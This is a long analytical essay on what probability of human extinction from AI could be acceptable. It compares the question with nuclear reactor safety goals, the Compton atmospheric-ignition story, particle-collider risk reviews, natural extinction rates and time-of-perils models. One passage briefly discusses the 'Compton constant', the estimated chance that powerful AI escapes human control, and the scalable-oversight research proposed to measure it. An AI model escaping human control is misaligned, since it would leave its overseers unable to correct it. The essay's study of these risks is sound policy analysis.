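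The policy behind the figures has not changed either. NRC staff proposed a revision in 2001, but the commissioners rejected it, and in late August 2026 the NRC's *Commission Policy Statements* still listed the 1986 goals with no later version. Their role for new reactors did change in 2026. An optional licensing route called Part 53 took effect on April 29, according to Hogan Lovells' *NRC finalizes new licensing framework for advanced reactors*. Applicants who choose it must propose a measure of the plant's overall risk and a target for it. The 1986 health goals are acceptable, but applicants may suggest others.

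During the consultation on Part 53, one commenter said it wasn't clear how the figures of 5 in 10 million and 2 in a million were derived. The NRC (2026) replied that the history of the goals was well documented, but did not repeat the calculation. In *Part 53*, the Breakthrough Institute, a think tank that supports nuclear power, criticises the new rule for never defining "safe enough" and expects most applicants to rely on established benchmarks. If they do, the 1980s figures will remain the standard in practice, though not a requirement.

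Radiation rules have traditionally required operators to keep doses "as low as reasonably achievable", even below the legal limit. *NRC Affirms Science Behind Radiation Standards* (Zhang, 2026) reports that a draft NRC rule would remove this requirement. The same phrase was dropped from the safety goals in 1983. Without the requirement, an operator who meets the limit has less reason to reduce the risk further, so exactly where the limit is set matters more.

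Rules that require a new system to be at least as safe as the one it replaces change in a more reassuring way. If a new train is safer than the old one, the next train has to match the new one, so the permitted risk per journey can only fall. This works only while each system replaces another, because a technology that does something new has no predecessor to compare it with.

### When the accident would be extinction

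Regulators wrote these rules for accidents that would leave most of the population alive. The NRC's numerical goals limit the risk to each person near a plant, so they treat 1,000 deaths in one accident like 1,000 deaths in separate accidents. Some safety criteria do distinguish the two, such as a limit on group risk for railway structures, described by Sykora et al., that varies with the size of the accident. The reactor safeguards committee's 1980 proposal raised the number of early deaths to the power of 1.2, which would make one accident with 1,000 deaths count as about 4,000 deaths. The NRC left this out of its final goals. Even that formula would make extinction only about 100 times as bad as eight billion separate deaths, and it would not count the people who would otherwise have been born later.

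Accident records also provide a check on calculated risks. By the end of 2011, the world's power reactors had run for about 14,500 reactor-years, and severe accidents had damaged the cores of five: one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima. That is about 1 in 3,000 per reactor-year, or 1 in 5,000 if Fukushima counts as a single accident, compared with the US benchmark of 1 in 10,000. Most of those reactors were outside the US and there were few accidents, but engineers still have reason to doubt more optimistic calculations. Estimates of extinction risk from AI can never be checked this way. Smaller AI accidents could reveal some of the ways systems fail, but estimating how often such failures would kill everyone would still require a model.

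Other industries can also make some amends after an accident. Insurers pay the victims of car crashes, and US law provides a compensation scheme for nuclear accidents. The prospect of paying gives companies a reason to be careful. Starr's 1981 proposal relied partly on this kind of self-interest, since a company whose reactor melts down loses an expensive asset. After extinction, nobody would be left to pay or receive compensation. An AI developer's owners would lose everything, but they could also lose everything in a much smaller disaster, so the threat of financial loss gives them no extra reason to prevent the larger one.

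A regulator who gets one of these limits wrong can usually correct it. The NRC tried out its safety goals for two years before finalizing them, and an authority can take self-driving cars off the road if they crash more often than human drivers. A positive risk balance is also an average over billions of journeys, so the actual result will be close to it. An AI system with a 1% chance of killing eight billion people has an expected toll of 80 million deaths, but it would either cause extinction or not, and nobody could revise the limit after an extinction.

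## Should AI be held to the natural extinction rate?

The safety rules for reactors and railways compare a new hazard with a risk that people already bear. For human extinction, the closest equivalent is the natural extinction rate. The argument for using it as a limit on AI has three premises:

1. Humanity has always lived with the natural rate.
2. An added risk that is small beside the natural rate barely changes humanity's prospects.
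3. Nobody can opt out of extinction, so people who build a technology that could cause it should impose only a risk that barely changes everyone's prospects.

The conclusion that AI should stay within the natural extinction rate can be read in two ways. A lenient version lets AI add as much risk as nature does. A strict version lets it add only a small fraction of that, taken here as 0.1%, which is the share that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's goals allow a nuclear plant to add to its neighbours' risk of death.

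| Limit on AI | Yearly risk allowed | Risk allowed over a century | Years of allowance equal to a one-off 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural rate, upper bound | 1 in 87,000 | 1 in 870 | 870 |
| Natural rate, Ord's best guess | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 0.1% of the upper bound | 1 in 87 million | 1 in 870,000 | 870,000 |
| 0.1% of Ord's best guess | 1 in 1 billion | 1 in 10 million | 10 million |

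The 1% AI system can still pass the lenient version if the period is long enough. To pass the strict version, it would need a period of at least 870,000 years, more than four times as long as modern humans have existed, so it fails for any sensible choice of period.

A calculation makes "barely changes" more exact. If natural extinction has a constant yearly probability μ and nothing else threatens humanity, the species will last another 1/μ years on average. Running an AI system with the same yearly extinction probability for one year removes a fraction μ of that expected future, or μ × 1/μ = 1 year, whatever the natural rate is. Each year of operation therefore shortens humanity's expected existence by about one year under the lenient version and about nine hours under the strict version.

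If the system ran forever, the lenient version would halve humanity's expected future. If it ran for 50 years, the lenient version would shorten that future by 50 years out of perhaps a million. The 1% system would shorten it by 10,000 years.

### Russell's 1 in 100 million

Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who co-wrote the standard textbook on AI, has proposed numbers close to the strict version. He told Whitworth (2025), in *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don't understand the risks*, that if an acceptable chance of a nuclear meltdown is 1 in 10 million a year, then an acceptable chance of extinction must be between 1 in 100 million and 1 in a billion. He concluded that AI systems are 100,000 to a million times too dangerous to allow.

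The reasoning is that extinction is worse than a meltdown, so the limit on its probability should be lower. But the starting point is already 1,000 times stricter than the NRC's benchmark for core damage, which is 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year. Dividing that benchmark by the same factor of 10 to 100 would give a limit between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a million a year, roughly the natural extinction rate.

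Russell's multiplier also implies that AI now carries a risk of around 1 in 1,000 a year. According to Whitworth, the chief executives of Google and Anthropic have put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10% and 25% respectively. Even the 10% estimate would average 1 in 1,000 a year only if it covered about a century.

Russell gave a different reason in a deposition on 2 December 2025 for Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. SecurityWeek reported that Musk's lawyers called him as a witness. In testimony quoted in PC Gamer's *The guy who literally wrote the textbook on AI*, he wanted confidence that the risk is comparable to or lower than the background risk "from asteroids and so on". He thought the level humanity would accept was closer to 1 in 100 million a year.

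Russell's limit matches Ord's figure for asteroids and comets, 1 in a million per century. But "and so on" could also cover supervolcanoes. Ord's figure for those is 100 times higher, so including them would raise the limit to about 1 in a million a year. As it stands, the limit is about 0.1% of the upper bound on natural risk, or 1% of Ord's best guess, and the 1% system would carry as much risk as the limit allows in a million years.

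In NDTV's *Chernobyl-Scale Disaster Warning In AI Pioneer Stuart Russell's Note To World*, Russell urges governments to set acceptable levels of risk for each type of consequence, not only extinction.

### Compton's three in a million

A much older limit on the acceptable risk of destroying the world dates from the early development of the atomic bomb, when calculations suggested that an explosion might set fire to the atmosphere. J. Robert Oppenheimer took the problem to Arthur Compton, the physicist who had hired him, as Becker Medical Library's *Oppenheimer* recounts. According to a 1959 magazine article by the writer Pearl Buck, summarised in Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*, Compton decided that the project should go ahead only if calculations put the chance of catastrophe below three in a million.

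The figure probably didn't come from a calculation. Adrian Kent, the physicist who criticised Tegmark and Bostrom's use of the Earth's age, looked into the story in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (2003). According to Kent, the Los Alamos report on the danger argues from well-established physics that a fusion reaction in the air would not sustain itself. The report leaves open a "distant probability" that the reaction might spread in some more complicated way, but doesn't estimate the risk. Hans Bethe, a leading physicist on the project, told Kent through an intermediary that Compton had made the number up "off the top of his head" and that it was far too large.

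Kent still infers that Compton said it, because Compton never publicly corrected Buck. But Compton had only three years to do so before he died in 1962. The available evidence supports a reported remark, with no known calculation behind it.

Compton and Oppenheimer pressed on because they feared that Germany would build a bomb first, and Compton was not comparing the bomb's risk with natural risk. His figure of three in a million would still fall within the lenient version of the natural-rate limit, since a one-off risk of that size equals about three months of natural risk at the upper bound, or three years at Ord's best guess.

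In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) define the "Compton constant" as the probability that powerful AI will escape human control. They call the Compton story apocryphal and give the figure in it as 3 in 100,000, ten times what Buck reported. They also present that figure as an upper estimate of the risk, whereas in Buck's account it was the limit on acceptable risk, and the estimate came out slightly below it. The Compton constant is also an estimate, so knowing it wouldn't settle how much risk to accept. It also covers loss of control, which need not end in extinction.

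To estimate the constant, Engels and colleagues propose testing how well weaker AI systems can supervise stronger ones. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) cites their programme as an example of promising research on the risk of losing control. They also consider what happens if humanity takes the same risk p again and again, at intervals of τ. The chance of still being in control falls to one half after

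t = τ × ln(1/2) / ln(1 − p)

If we took a 1% risk of AI catastrophe every year, the cumulative probability of catastrophe would reach 50% in 69 years. At a natural extinction rate of 1 in 87,000 a year, the probability of extinction would take about 60,000 years to reach 50%.

### What physicists accepted from particle colliders

In 1999, physicists had to decide what probability of destroying the Earth was small enough to accept from a new particle collider at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York. Some people worried that its collisions might create a "killer strangelet", a hypothetical particle that would turn ordinary matter into more of itself until it consumed the planet. Two groups of physicists reviewed the danger, one for Brookhaven and one at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory.

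Both groups gave theoretical reasons to think that killer strangelets don't exist, and looked for evidence in nature. Cosmic rays have been causing similar collisions for billions of years. If those collisions produced killer strangelets, they would probably have destroyed the Moon or set off more exploding stars than astronomers observe.

Kent lists the upper bounds that the two groups derived for the collider's planned ten-year life. Using Ord's best guess of the natural rate, the lenient version of the natural-rate limit would allow a risk of 1 in 100,000 over ten years, and the strict version would allow 1 in 100 million.

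| Upper bound on the risk | Evidence | Expected deaths among 6 billion people | Lenient version | Strict version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | Moon, most cautious assumptions | 60,000 | Exactly at the limit | Fails |
| 1 in 500,000 | Moon, intermediate assumptions | 12,000 | Passes | Fails |
| 1 in 50 million | Exploding stars | 120 | Passes | Fails |
| 1 in 50 billion | Moon, least cautious assumptions | 0.12 | Passes | Passes |

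The CERN group called its bound of 1 in 50 million "safe and stringent". Kent objected that the bound allows 120 expected deaths, and that no government would have authorised the collider if it had been certain to kill 120 people. A small chance of killing everyone is at least as bad as the certain loss of the expected number of deaths if society is averse to risk and N deaths are at least N times as bad as one. The leader of the CERN panel thought it "absurd" to multiply the probability by the world's population.

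Kent derives his own limit from British rules on radioactive waste, which don't permit a risk above 1 in a million a year of an event that would kill about five people. Extinction would kill about a billion times as many, so a consistent limit would be about a billion times lower, or 1 in 10^15 a year. Every bound in the table is higher than that. By the same reasoning, Russell's 1 in 100 million is ten million times too high.

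All four figures are upper bounds, and the true risk may well have been zero. The Brookhaven group considered the theoretical arguments sufficient on their own, and after Kent's criticism it withdrew its statements that some of the bounds left "a comfortable margin of error". The bounds from the Moon aren't especially cautious, because they use the strangelet rate at which the Moon would have had a 37% chance of surviving until now. The 1-in-10 cut-off that Snyder-Beattie and colleagues applied to human survival would make them 2.3 times higher.

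Nobody can produce even this sort of evidence for AI. Collisions like Brookhaven's have happened naturally for billions of years, which is evidence about how large the risk from colliders was, but no advanced AI system has ever arisen naturally. The natural extinction rate can therefore be used only as a comparison for AI risk, not to estimate how large that risk is.

Some people at Brookhaven and CERN did discuss using nature in that second way. Under their "asteroid test", an artificial extinction risk is acceptable if it is below the risk of extinction by asteroid, which Kent puts at about 1 in a billion a year. A more conservative form requires it to be very small compared with the asteroid risk. These are the lenient and strict versions of the natural-rate limit, with the asteroid risk used in place of the total natural risk. Kent had the impression that many thoughtful people found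 some version of this reasoning sensible and that other equally thoughtful people found it irrational. Kent sympathized with the second group.

### Why nature should be the standard

Fischhoff's objection to Starr, that people can put up with a risk without accepting it, applies to natural risks too. Putting up with natural risks also doesn't give anyone else the right to add to them. Kent points out that nearly everyone now alive will die within 120 years, but an industry that killed 10,000 bystanders a year could hardly defend itself by saying that natural deaths far outnumber the ones it caused. Asteroid impacts are also partly avoidable, and people who spend money working out how to deflect asteroids have presumably not accepted the risk.

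A defender of the limit can drop the claim that people accept natural extinction risk and argue only that an extra risk of 1 in a billion a year would shorten humanity's expected future by very little. But Kent's imaginary industry would also shorten average lifespans by very little, and it would still be an outrage. A risk of 1 in a billion a year probably looks tolerable because it amounts to eight expected deaths a year worldwide, fewer than many useful industries cause. That is an absolute standard, and it doesn't depend on the natural extinction rate.

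Natural origin has no moral weight either. It makes no difference to the victims whether an asteroid or a machine kills them, so comparing AI with asteroids rather than with nuclear war seems arbitrary. The best reply is that the natural rate is a more practical benchmark, because nobody is to blame for it and no company or government can raise it to get a looser limit, as they could by raising the risk of nuclear war.

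The origin of a risk does affect who is responsible for it. Nobody is to blame for an asteroid impact, but an AI developer chooses to expose eight billion people to a risk they never agreed to. Russell has accused technology executives of playing Russian roulette, according to *Big Tech execs playing 'Russian roulette' in the AI arms race* (Bove, 2026). In a conversation with Whitworth, he asked what gives people who want AI built as fast as possible the right to make humanity go extinct without asking everyone else. If consent matters this much, developers may owe people a limit below the natural extinction rate, and they ought to find out what risk people would accept.

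Opinion polls give only a rough idea of how much AI risk the public would tolerate. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (September 2026), 73% of respondents were concerned about a potential threat to human survival and 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* found that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it. These results measure worry and support for rules, but someone worried about AI might accept a risk of 1 in 100 million a year or reject any risk at all.

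To measure tolerance, a survey would need to explain what such small probabilities mean and what people would get in return. The answers would probably depend a good deal on the wording. Russell bases his figure for what humanity would accept on the comparison with asteroids, so such polling could prove it wrong.

### Eight thousand deaths a year

A risk of 1 in a million a year is small for one person. Spread over eight billion people, however, it comes to 8,000 expected deaths a year, and the upper bound of 1 in 87,000 comes to 92,000. The mathematician Timothy Gowers uses the same arithmetic to argue for safety research. If mathematicians could reduce the probability of extinction by 0.1%, they would save more than eight million lives in expectation, according to Gowers (2026), in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*

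One reply is that societies accept expected deaths all the time. Cars kill more than a million people a year, and hardly anyone wants to ban them. If AI prevented more than 8,000 deaths a year, say through better medicine, then on average fewer of the people alive today would die. This reply is fair, but it counts only people alive today, and extinction, unlike car crashes, would also prevent any future generations.

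Including future people makes the expected loss of life much larger. Kent supposes that ten billion people at a time, each living for 100 years, could inhabit the Earth for another billion years, which gives 10^17 future lives. A risk of 1 in a million a year would then mean an expected loss of 100 billion lives for every year it lasted, and Kent's proposed limit falls from 1 in 10^15 to 1 in 10^22 a year.

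A billion-year future is hard to reconcile with a natural extinction rate of 1 in a million a year, because at that rate humanity would last only a million years on average. With a million-year future, the expected loss falls to 100 million lives a year, which is still 12,500 times the 8,000 expected deaths among people alive now. Kent admits that counting future lives is controversial, since it is unclear who loses when future people never exist. The argument will not persuade those who think killing everyone is no worse than killing almost everyone.

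### When the limit may be too strict

The natural rate might also be too low a limit. The calculation of humanity's expected future assumed that nature was the only other danger. If weapons and other human inventions bring the background risk to 0.1% a year, humanity can expect to last only another 1,000 years. A year of AI at a risk of 1 in 87,000 would then shorten that future by about four days, and even the 1% system would shorten it by only ten years.

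Kent calls this reasoning the argument of dominant risk, and asks why one distressingly high risk should justify taking another that people could easily avoid. The ten-year figure also depends on the background risk lasting forever. Suppose it stays at 0.1% a year for a century and then falls to Ord's natural rate. Humanity would have a 90% chance of surviving the century and could then expect another million years, so the 1% system would shorten its expected future by about 9,000 years rather than ten.

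An estimate of 0.1% a year for background extinction risk may be far too high. One commenter on the LessWrong post *On extinction risk over time and AI* thinks literal extinction from anything other than advanced AI is extremely unlikely for the foreseeable future.

A more serious difficulty is that a limit based on the risk from asteroids ignores a technology's benefits. A collider offers knowledge of physics, while AI might cure diseases and make everyone richer. Kent thinks this objection is partly fair. Large benefits can justify a risk without making it negligible, so a developer who relies on them has to argue that the risk is worth taking.

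That suggests a more modest use for the natural rate. A developer might need no special justification for a risk below the strict version of the limit, but for a higher risk would have to show that the benefits are large enough and go to the people who bear the risk. This wouldn't automatically rule out the 1% system, but its developer would have to justify 80 million expected deaths.

*On extinction risk over time and AI* argues that cures and economic growth do not justify risking extinction, because people who can be persuaded to take that risk once can be persuaded again, until one of the risks ends in extinction. The post makes exceptions if the alternative is a fate worse than extinction, such as permanent tyranny, or if there is a convincing case that AI would lower the overall risk of extinction.

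## Accepting AI risk in order to end other dangers

A world without advanced AI would still have nuclear weapons and the means to engineer pandemics. If AI could end such dangers for good, humanity might last longer on average by taking one large risk than by living with smaller risks forever.

### Build now or never

Suppose humanity must either build advanced AI today or never build it. Without AI, the background risk has a constant hazard rate h0, so humanity lasts 1/h0 years on average. With AI, there is a probability p that the transition causes extinction at once. If the transition goes well, the hazard rate is h1 from then on, and humanity lasts another 1/h1 years on average. Building AI gives the longer expected survival time if

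(1 − p)/h1 > 1/h0, which means p < 1 − h1/h0

The table takes h0 as 0.1% a year, at which humanity would last 1,000 years on average without AI.

| Hazard rate after a safe transition | Expected survival after a safe transition | Limit on p | Expected survival if p is 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% a year (no fall) | 1,000 years | 0 | 990 years |
| 0.099% | 1,010 years | 1% | 1,000 years |
| 0.05% | 2,000 years | 50% | 1,980 years |
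| 0.01% | 10,000 years | 90% | 9,900 years |
| 0.001% | 100,000 years | 99% | 99,000 years |

The AI system with a 1% chance of causing catastrophe passes this test if it permanently lowers the background hazard by slightly more than 1%. The test is far more lenient than the natural-rate limits.

Part of the reason is that the rule uses average survival time. At the 99% limit, AI kills everyone in 99 cases out of 100, and the average is no lower than without AI only because humanity lasts an average of 100,000 years in the remaining case. Someone who cared about the median would set a much lower limit. Without AI, humanity has a 50% chance of lasting at least 693 years. With AI, the median is zero if the probability of catastrophe is above 50%. If AI must not lower the median, the limit is 29% when AI halves the hazard and just under 50% when it cuts the hazard a hundredfold.

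The formula also depends only on the ratio h1/h0, so it gives the same limit in a safe world as in a dangerous one. Suppose nature were the only threat, with a 1 in a million chance of causing extinction each year, and AI could cut that chance to 1 in 100 million. Under the formula, a 99% chance of immediate extinction would still be acceptable, although humanity could otherwise expect another million years. The formula counts only years of human existence, and the same comparison applied to the lifespans of people alive today gives different limits.

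### The time of perils

The limit on tolerable AI risk is zero unless there is a lasting fall in the hazard rate. According to the time-of-perils hypothesis, existential risk is high now but will drop to a very low level and stay there if humanity survives this period.

The name comes from the astronomer Carl Sagan, who imagined that on many planets a species discovers science, gains the power to destroy itself, and then either learns to limit that power or dies out. In a 2023 EA Forum report, David Bernard of the research group Rethink Priorities credits the general idea to Sagan and the philosopher Derek Parfit. Parfit argued in 1984 that a war that killed everyone would be many times worse than one that killed 99% of people. Ord calls the dangerous period the Precipice, which is also the title of his 2020 book.

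Ord's book also estimates the chance that each danger causes an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years. For the dangers other than AI, the last column below gives each one's share of their total hazard rate, calculated from these estimates.

| Danger | Ord's estimate for the next 100 years | Share of the risk without AI |
|---|---|---|
| AI that humans fail to align with their values | 1 in 10 | – |
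| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 | 37% |
| Unforeseen human-made dangers | 1 in 30 | 37% |
| Other human-made dangers | 1 in 50 | 22% |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 | 1.1% |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 | 1.1% |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 | 1.1% |
| Natural pandemics and supervolcanoes | 1 in 10,000 each | 0.2% together |

If these dangers are independent, the ones other than AI together pose a risk of about 8.7% per century, or 0.09% a year. A background rate of 0.1% a year is therefore close to Ord's view, although his estimates also cover permanent collapse and dystopia.

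Ord warns that each estimate could easily be three times too high or too low. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates*, a forum post about these numbers, finds even that margin surprisingly precise for such a subject. It's unclear whether the 1 in 10 for AI includes, say, a dictator who uses an obedient AI system to take permanent control. The "other" dangers include dystopian governments, nanotechnology, and microbes brought back from other planets. In a 2024 lecture, *The Precipice revisited*, Ord judged that the risk from climate change had fallen since he wrote the book and the risk from nuclear war had risen.

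### How much a safer future is worth

In *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (2022), the philosopher David Thorstad distinguishes the belief that the present is dangerous from the belief that the danger will pass. He uses a model that Ord and Thomas Adamczewski developed.

In the simplest version, every century of human existence has the same value v and carries the same extinction risk r. The expected value of the future is then v(1 − r)/r. The future is worth four centuries if r is 20% and 999 if r is 0.1%.

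Suppose somebody cuts this century's risk, r, by a fraction f and leaves the risk in later centuries unchanged. The chance of surviving this century rises by fr. Surviving it is worth v/r, counting this century and everything that might follow, so the cut is worth fr × v/r = fv, which doesn't depend on r. Halving this century's risk is therefore worth half as much as one century, whether the risk falls from 20% to 10% or from 2% to 1%. If the risk stays high, whoever survives this century will probably die out soon afterwards, so saving them achieves less. This weakens the common argument that prevention should come first because extinction is likely.

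The argument still fails for people who think the risk is high, even if later centuries are more valuable. If the value of a century grows with the square of the time that has passed, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth as much as 4.5 centuries like the present one when the risk per century is 20%, but almost 50,000 when it is 0.2%.

A permanent reduction is worth more. Cutting a 20% risk by nine-tenths in every future century would lengthen the expected future from 4 centuries to 49. Thorstad considers this gain of 45 centuries modest beside the astronomical values that some philosophers attach to preventing extinction. But under the build-now-or-never rule, it puts the limit on p at 1 − 4/49, or 92%. The rule permits a huge risk even if AI would only make the future several times longer.

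Thorstad then lets the perils end. Risk stays at r for N centuries and afterwards drops to a lower level, rl. The value of cutting this century's risk by f becomes

fv[1 − (1 − r)^N] + fr(1 − r)^(N − 1) × v(1 − rl)/rl

The first term covers the centuries within the perils and is always less than v. The second term is the product of the extra chance of surviving this century, the chance of surviving the rest of the perils, and the value of the safe future beyond them. The table gives the value, in centuries, of a 10% cut in this century's risk when r is 20%.

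| Risk per century after the perils | Perils last 2 centuries | 5 centuries | 10 centuries | 20 centuries | 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 8.3 | 2.8 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 82 | 26.9 | 3.0 | 0.1 |

Reducing risk is enormously valuable only if the period of peril is short and the risk afterwards is tiny. *High risk, low reward*, the later journal version of Thorstad's paper, explains why with an example. A person who faces a 20% chance of dying on each day of this weekend, and a long life afterwards, should spend heavily on surviving the weekend. If the same daily risk lasted all year, they would almost certainly die whatever they did, and might as well enjoy the time left.

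Supporters of AI can accept all this and reply that AI is how humanity gets from the second situation to the first. If the perils would otherwise last 20 centuries, the case for accepting AI risk depends almost entirely on whether AI can end them in one.

### Would the danger fall and stay low?

Thorstad thinks the time-of-perils hypothesis is probably false. People who consider the present dangerous usually blame new technology. Future technology will be even more powerful, so the same reasoning could lead them to expect more danger later. They need a reason to think humanity will learn to manage it.

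Sagan hoped that wisdom would catch up with power, and Ord similarly hopes that humanity will acquire virtues such as patience and unity. Thorstad asks how far these could lower the risk. If a country with 5% of the world's population started caring about everyone instead of only its own citizens, it would attach twenty times as much importance to preventing extinction. That is much smaller than the 2,000-fold fall in risk from 20% per century to 0.01%. The comparison is a bit loose, because caring twenty times as much could lower the risk by more or less than a factor of twenty. A treaty that removed the most dangerous weapons might lower it far more. But nobody has explained in detail how greater wisdom would produce such a steep fall and then keep the risk down.

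Economic growth might do it. Leopold Aschenbrenner modelled existential risk at time t as

δ_t = δ × C_t^ε × H_t^(−β)

where C is the output of consumer goods, H is the output of safety measures, and δ, ε and β are constants. As people get richer, an extra gadget matters less to them and they have more to lose, so they shift workers into safety. Under certain conditions, risk rises at first and then falls exponentially towards zero. Thorstad calls this probably the best argument for the hypothesis, but objects that the main dangers come from technology and not from consumption. Safety research can also create danger. A machine that can push an asteroid away from the Earth can push one towards it. And the model assumes that society spends the ideal amount on safety, whereas each country would rather let the others pay.

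Space settlement would protect people from dangers confined to one planet. Asteroids and supervolcanoes are unlikely to devastate two planets in quick succession, but natural dangers make up a tiny part of the total risk, which Ord puts at 1 in 6 for the next hundred years. Thorstad doubts that a few colonists on Mars would be much of an obstacle to a superintelligent machine that had taken over the Earth. Settlements many light years apart would be safer, but we are thousands of years from building them. In *Space settlement and the time of perils*, a critique of Thorstad, Rendall (2024) agrees that tackling particular dangers won't be enough and suspects that humanity won't last without some "real game-changer".

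Each of these routes would end the perils without advanced AI, so each is a reason to accept less risk from AI. Thorstad's objections to them therefore support accepting more. If wisdom, wealth and space settlement can't end the danger, the choice is closer to one between building AI and staying in danger forever, which is the case with the highest limits on AI risk.

Some readers of a forum version of the paper, also called *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, questioned the assumption that risk stays constant. One pointed out that engineers routinely cut failure rates by more than a factor of 2,000, and that a population of 10^20 should be harder to wipe out than one of 10^10. Thorstad replied that in most models, humanity has no chance of surviving forever unless risk keeps falling exponentially or faster. A slower fall can be enough. If the risk in century n is 20%/n²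 (20%, 5%, 2.2% and so on), the chance of surviving forever is about 70%. But Thorstad is right that a continuing fall in risk needs an explanation.

Another reader was more surprised that risk should be high now, after such a long safe history, and argued that anyone who accepts this shouldn't find it much stranger for risk to go back down. The reply was that a quantity that drifts at random, or makes rare sudden jumps, tends to stay near its new level. This disagreement is hard to resolve without discussing particular technologies, and AI is the obvious one.

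Thorstad explicitly leaves AI out of both versions of the paper, so these objections don't rule out AI ending the perils. The usual argument is that AI which reliably shares human values would stop anyone from building a hostile system, detect engineered viruses early and perhaps enforce peace. The researcher Carl Shulman, whom Bernard quotes in the EA Forum report, thinks civilisation will more likely than not reach a state where the yearly extinction risk is close to zero.

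Bernard lists 18 premises that a strong version of this story may need. Five of them bear directly on whether the hazard rate falls and stays low. AI must be able to solve the other problems, must stop hostile AI, and must keep its values indefinitely. Malicious people must never control it, and no unknown danger can remain. Some of these may be harder politically than technically. Preventing every engineered pandemic, for example, might take more surveillance than people would tolerate.

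Bernard calculates that if all 18 premises were necessary and independent, and each had a 50% chance of being true, the whole story would have a probability of 0.00038%. At 75% each, the figure is 0.56%. Bernard offers these figures only as an illustration, because the premises are related and some may be unnecessary. Several concern how good the future would be, which doesn't affect survival time. With just the five premises, the same method gives 3% at 50% each and 24% at 75% each.

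Doubt of this kind lowers the limit on p surprisingly little. Let q be the probability that a safe transition cuts a 0.1% annual hazard a hundredfold, and assume that otherwise the hazard stays the same. Expected survival after a safe transition is then 1,000 × (1 + 99q) years. The limit on p is about 75% if q is 3%, and about 50% if q is 1%. The AI system with a 1% risk of catastrophe is within the limit if q is above about 1 in 9,800.

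This happens because only the losses have a limit. Without AI, humanity can expect to last another 1,000 years, so a failed gamble loses at most 1,000 years on average, while a successful one adds 99,000. A rule that accepts 80 million expected deaths for a 1-in-9,800 chance of success is hard to defend. As Bernard says, people can avoid this result by giving less weight to small probabilities. They can also re-examine the assumption that the danger would otherwise last forever.

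### If the perils would end without AI

Suppose the perils would end without AI after T years, at which point the hazard rate would fall to the same h1 that AI offers. Humanity survives until then with probability e^(−h0T), and building AI now gives the longer expected survival time only if

p < (1 − e^(−h0T)) × (1 − h1/h0)

The first factor is the chance that humanity would have died out while waiting, and the second is the old limit. The table again uses an h0 of 0.1% a year and a hundredfold fall.

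| Years until the perils end without AI | Chance of surviving until then | Limit on p |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99.0% | 0.99% |
| 50 | 95.1% | 4.8% |
| 100 | 90.5% | 9.4% |
| 200 | 81.9% | 17.9% |
| 1,000 | 36.8% | 62.6% |
| Never | 0 | 99% |

If the perils would last another 200 years, the limit falls from 99% to about 18%. It can't exceed 18.1%, the chance of extinction during those 200 years, however low h1 is. The prospect of a vast future no longer raises the limit, because humanity has a good chance of reaching that future either way.

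If Ord's estimate of 1 in 10 for AI is read as a one-off risk, it is acceptable under this rule only if the other dangers, at 0.09% a year on his estimates, would last more than about 117 years without AI. For the 1% AI system, they would have to last more than about 11 years. Both figures assume that AI ends the danger immediately and that nobody could build a safer system later. Allowing for delay would further lower the acceptable AI risk.

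The size of the background risk matters a great deal here, though it made no difference to the build-now-or-never rule. With a background rate of 0.01% a year and the same hundredfold fall, 200 years of peril justify an AI risk of only about 2%. One participant in an online discussion of Ord's numbers thinks they are far too high and puts the chance of extinction from nuclear war at about 6 in a trillion a year. If nuclear war were the only danger, the limit on AI risk would be roughly 1 in 850 million. People who agree on the formula can therefore disagree by a factor of more than 100 million about how much AI risk to accept.

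### What AI would remove and what it would add

AI lowers the hazard rate only if it removes more danger than it adds. By Ord's estimates, completely ending the risks from nuclear war, climate change and other environmental damage would cut the background risk (the total without AI) by just 3%, so even the build-now-or-never rule would allow a transition risk of only 3%. Ending engineered pandemics as well would bring the reduction to about 40%. Most of the remaining risk comes from unforeseen and miscellaneous human-made dangers, which faster research could easily make worse. If AI doubled those dangers while eliminating all the other background risks, the total would rise by almost a fifth and the limit on p would be zero.

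This could happen even if the AI did what its users wanted. Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, argues that the fundamental danger of superintelligence is the power it gives people, including easier access to dangerous technologies, whether or not a system ever escapes control. The knowledge that lets an AI system design a vaccine is probably also useful for designing a virus. Defenders would have AI too, so the net effect depends on whether attack or defence gains more, which could differ between viruses and nuclear missiles. The order of events also matters, because a technology that ends a danger in 2060 is no help if it makes that danger much worse in 2040.

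One forum user tried to turn this balance into a limit for each new AI model. Asked what level of risk would justify ending a pause on AI development, the user proposed a 1 in 10,000 chance of extinction per model, roughly their estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5. A major reason was that AI might reduce the other risks on Ord's list. The user would have accepted a higher risk given a concrete plan for using AI against pandemics and other human-made dangers, but thought AI would probably increase those risks before reducing them.

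Another participant called the proposal "wild" because a 1 in 10,000 risk to eight billion people amounts to 800,000 expected deaths. Someone else replied, fairly, that choices about human extinction always involve enormous numbers of lives on both sides. At a background rate of 0.1% a year, other dangers already cause eight million expected deaths annually. A model with a 1 in 10,000 risk would therefore break even if it lowered that rate by a tenth for one year, or brought the end of the perils forward by about five weeks.

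A third participant estimated a much higher toll of 68 million expected deaths by assuming that deaths from AI would follow the same statistical pattern as deaths in wars. But the calculation uses 25 million deaths as the minimum for any release, and the release of GPT-5 in 2025 did not cause that many.

The proposal's weak point is that its author had no particular plan for reducing the other risks. Without one, accepting the limit means accepting 800,000 expected deaths for a benefit that is only hoped for. The limit also applies to each model separately, so about 100 models at 1 in 10,000 each would together carry the same risk as the 1% AI system.

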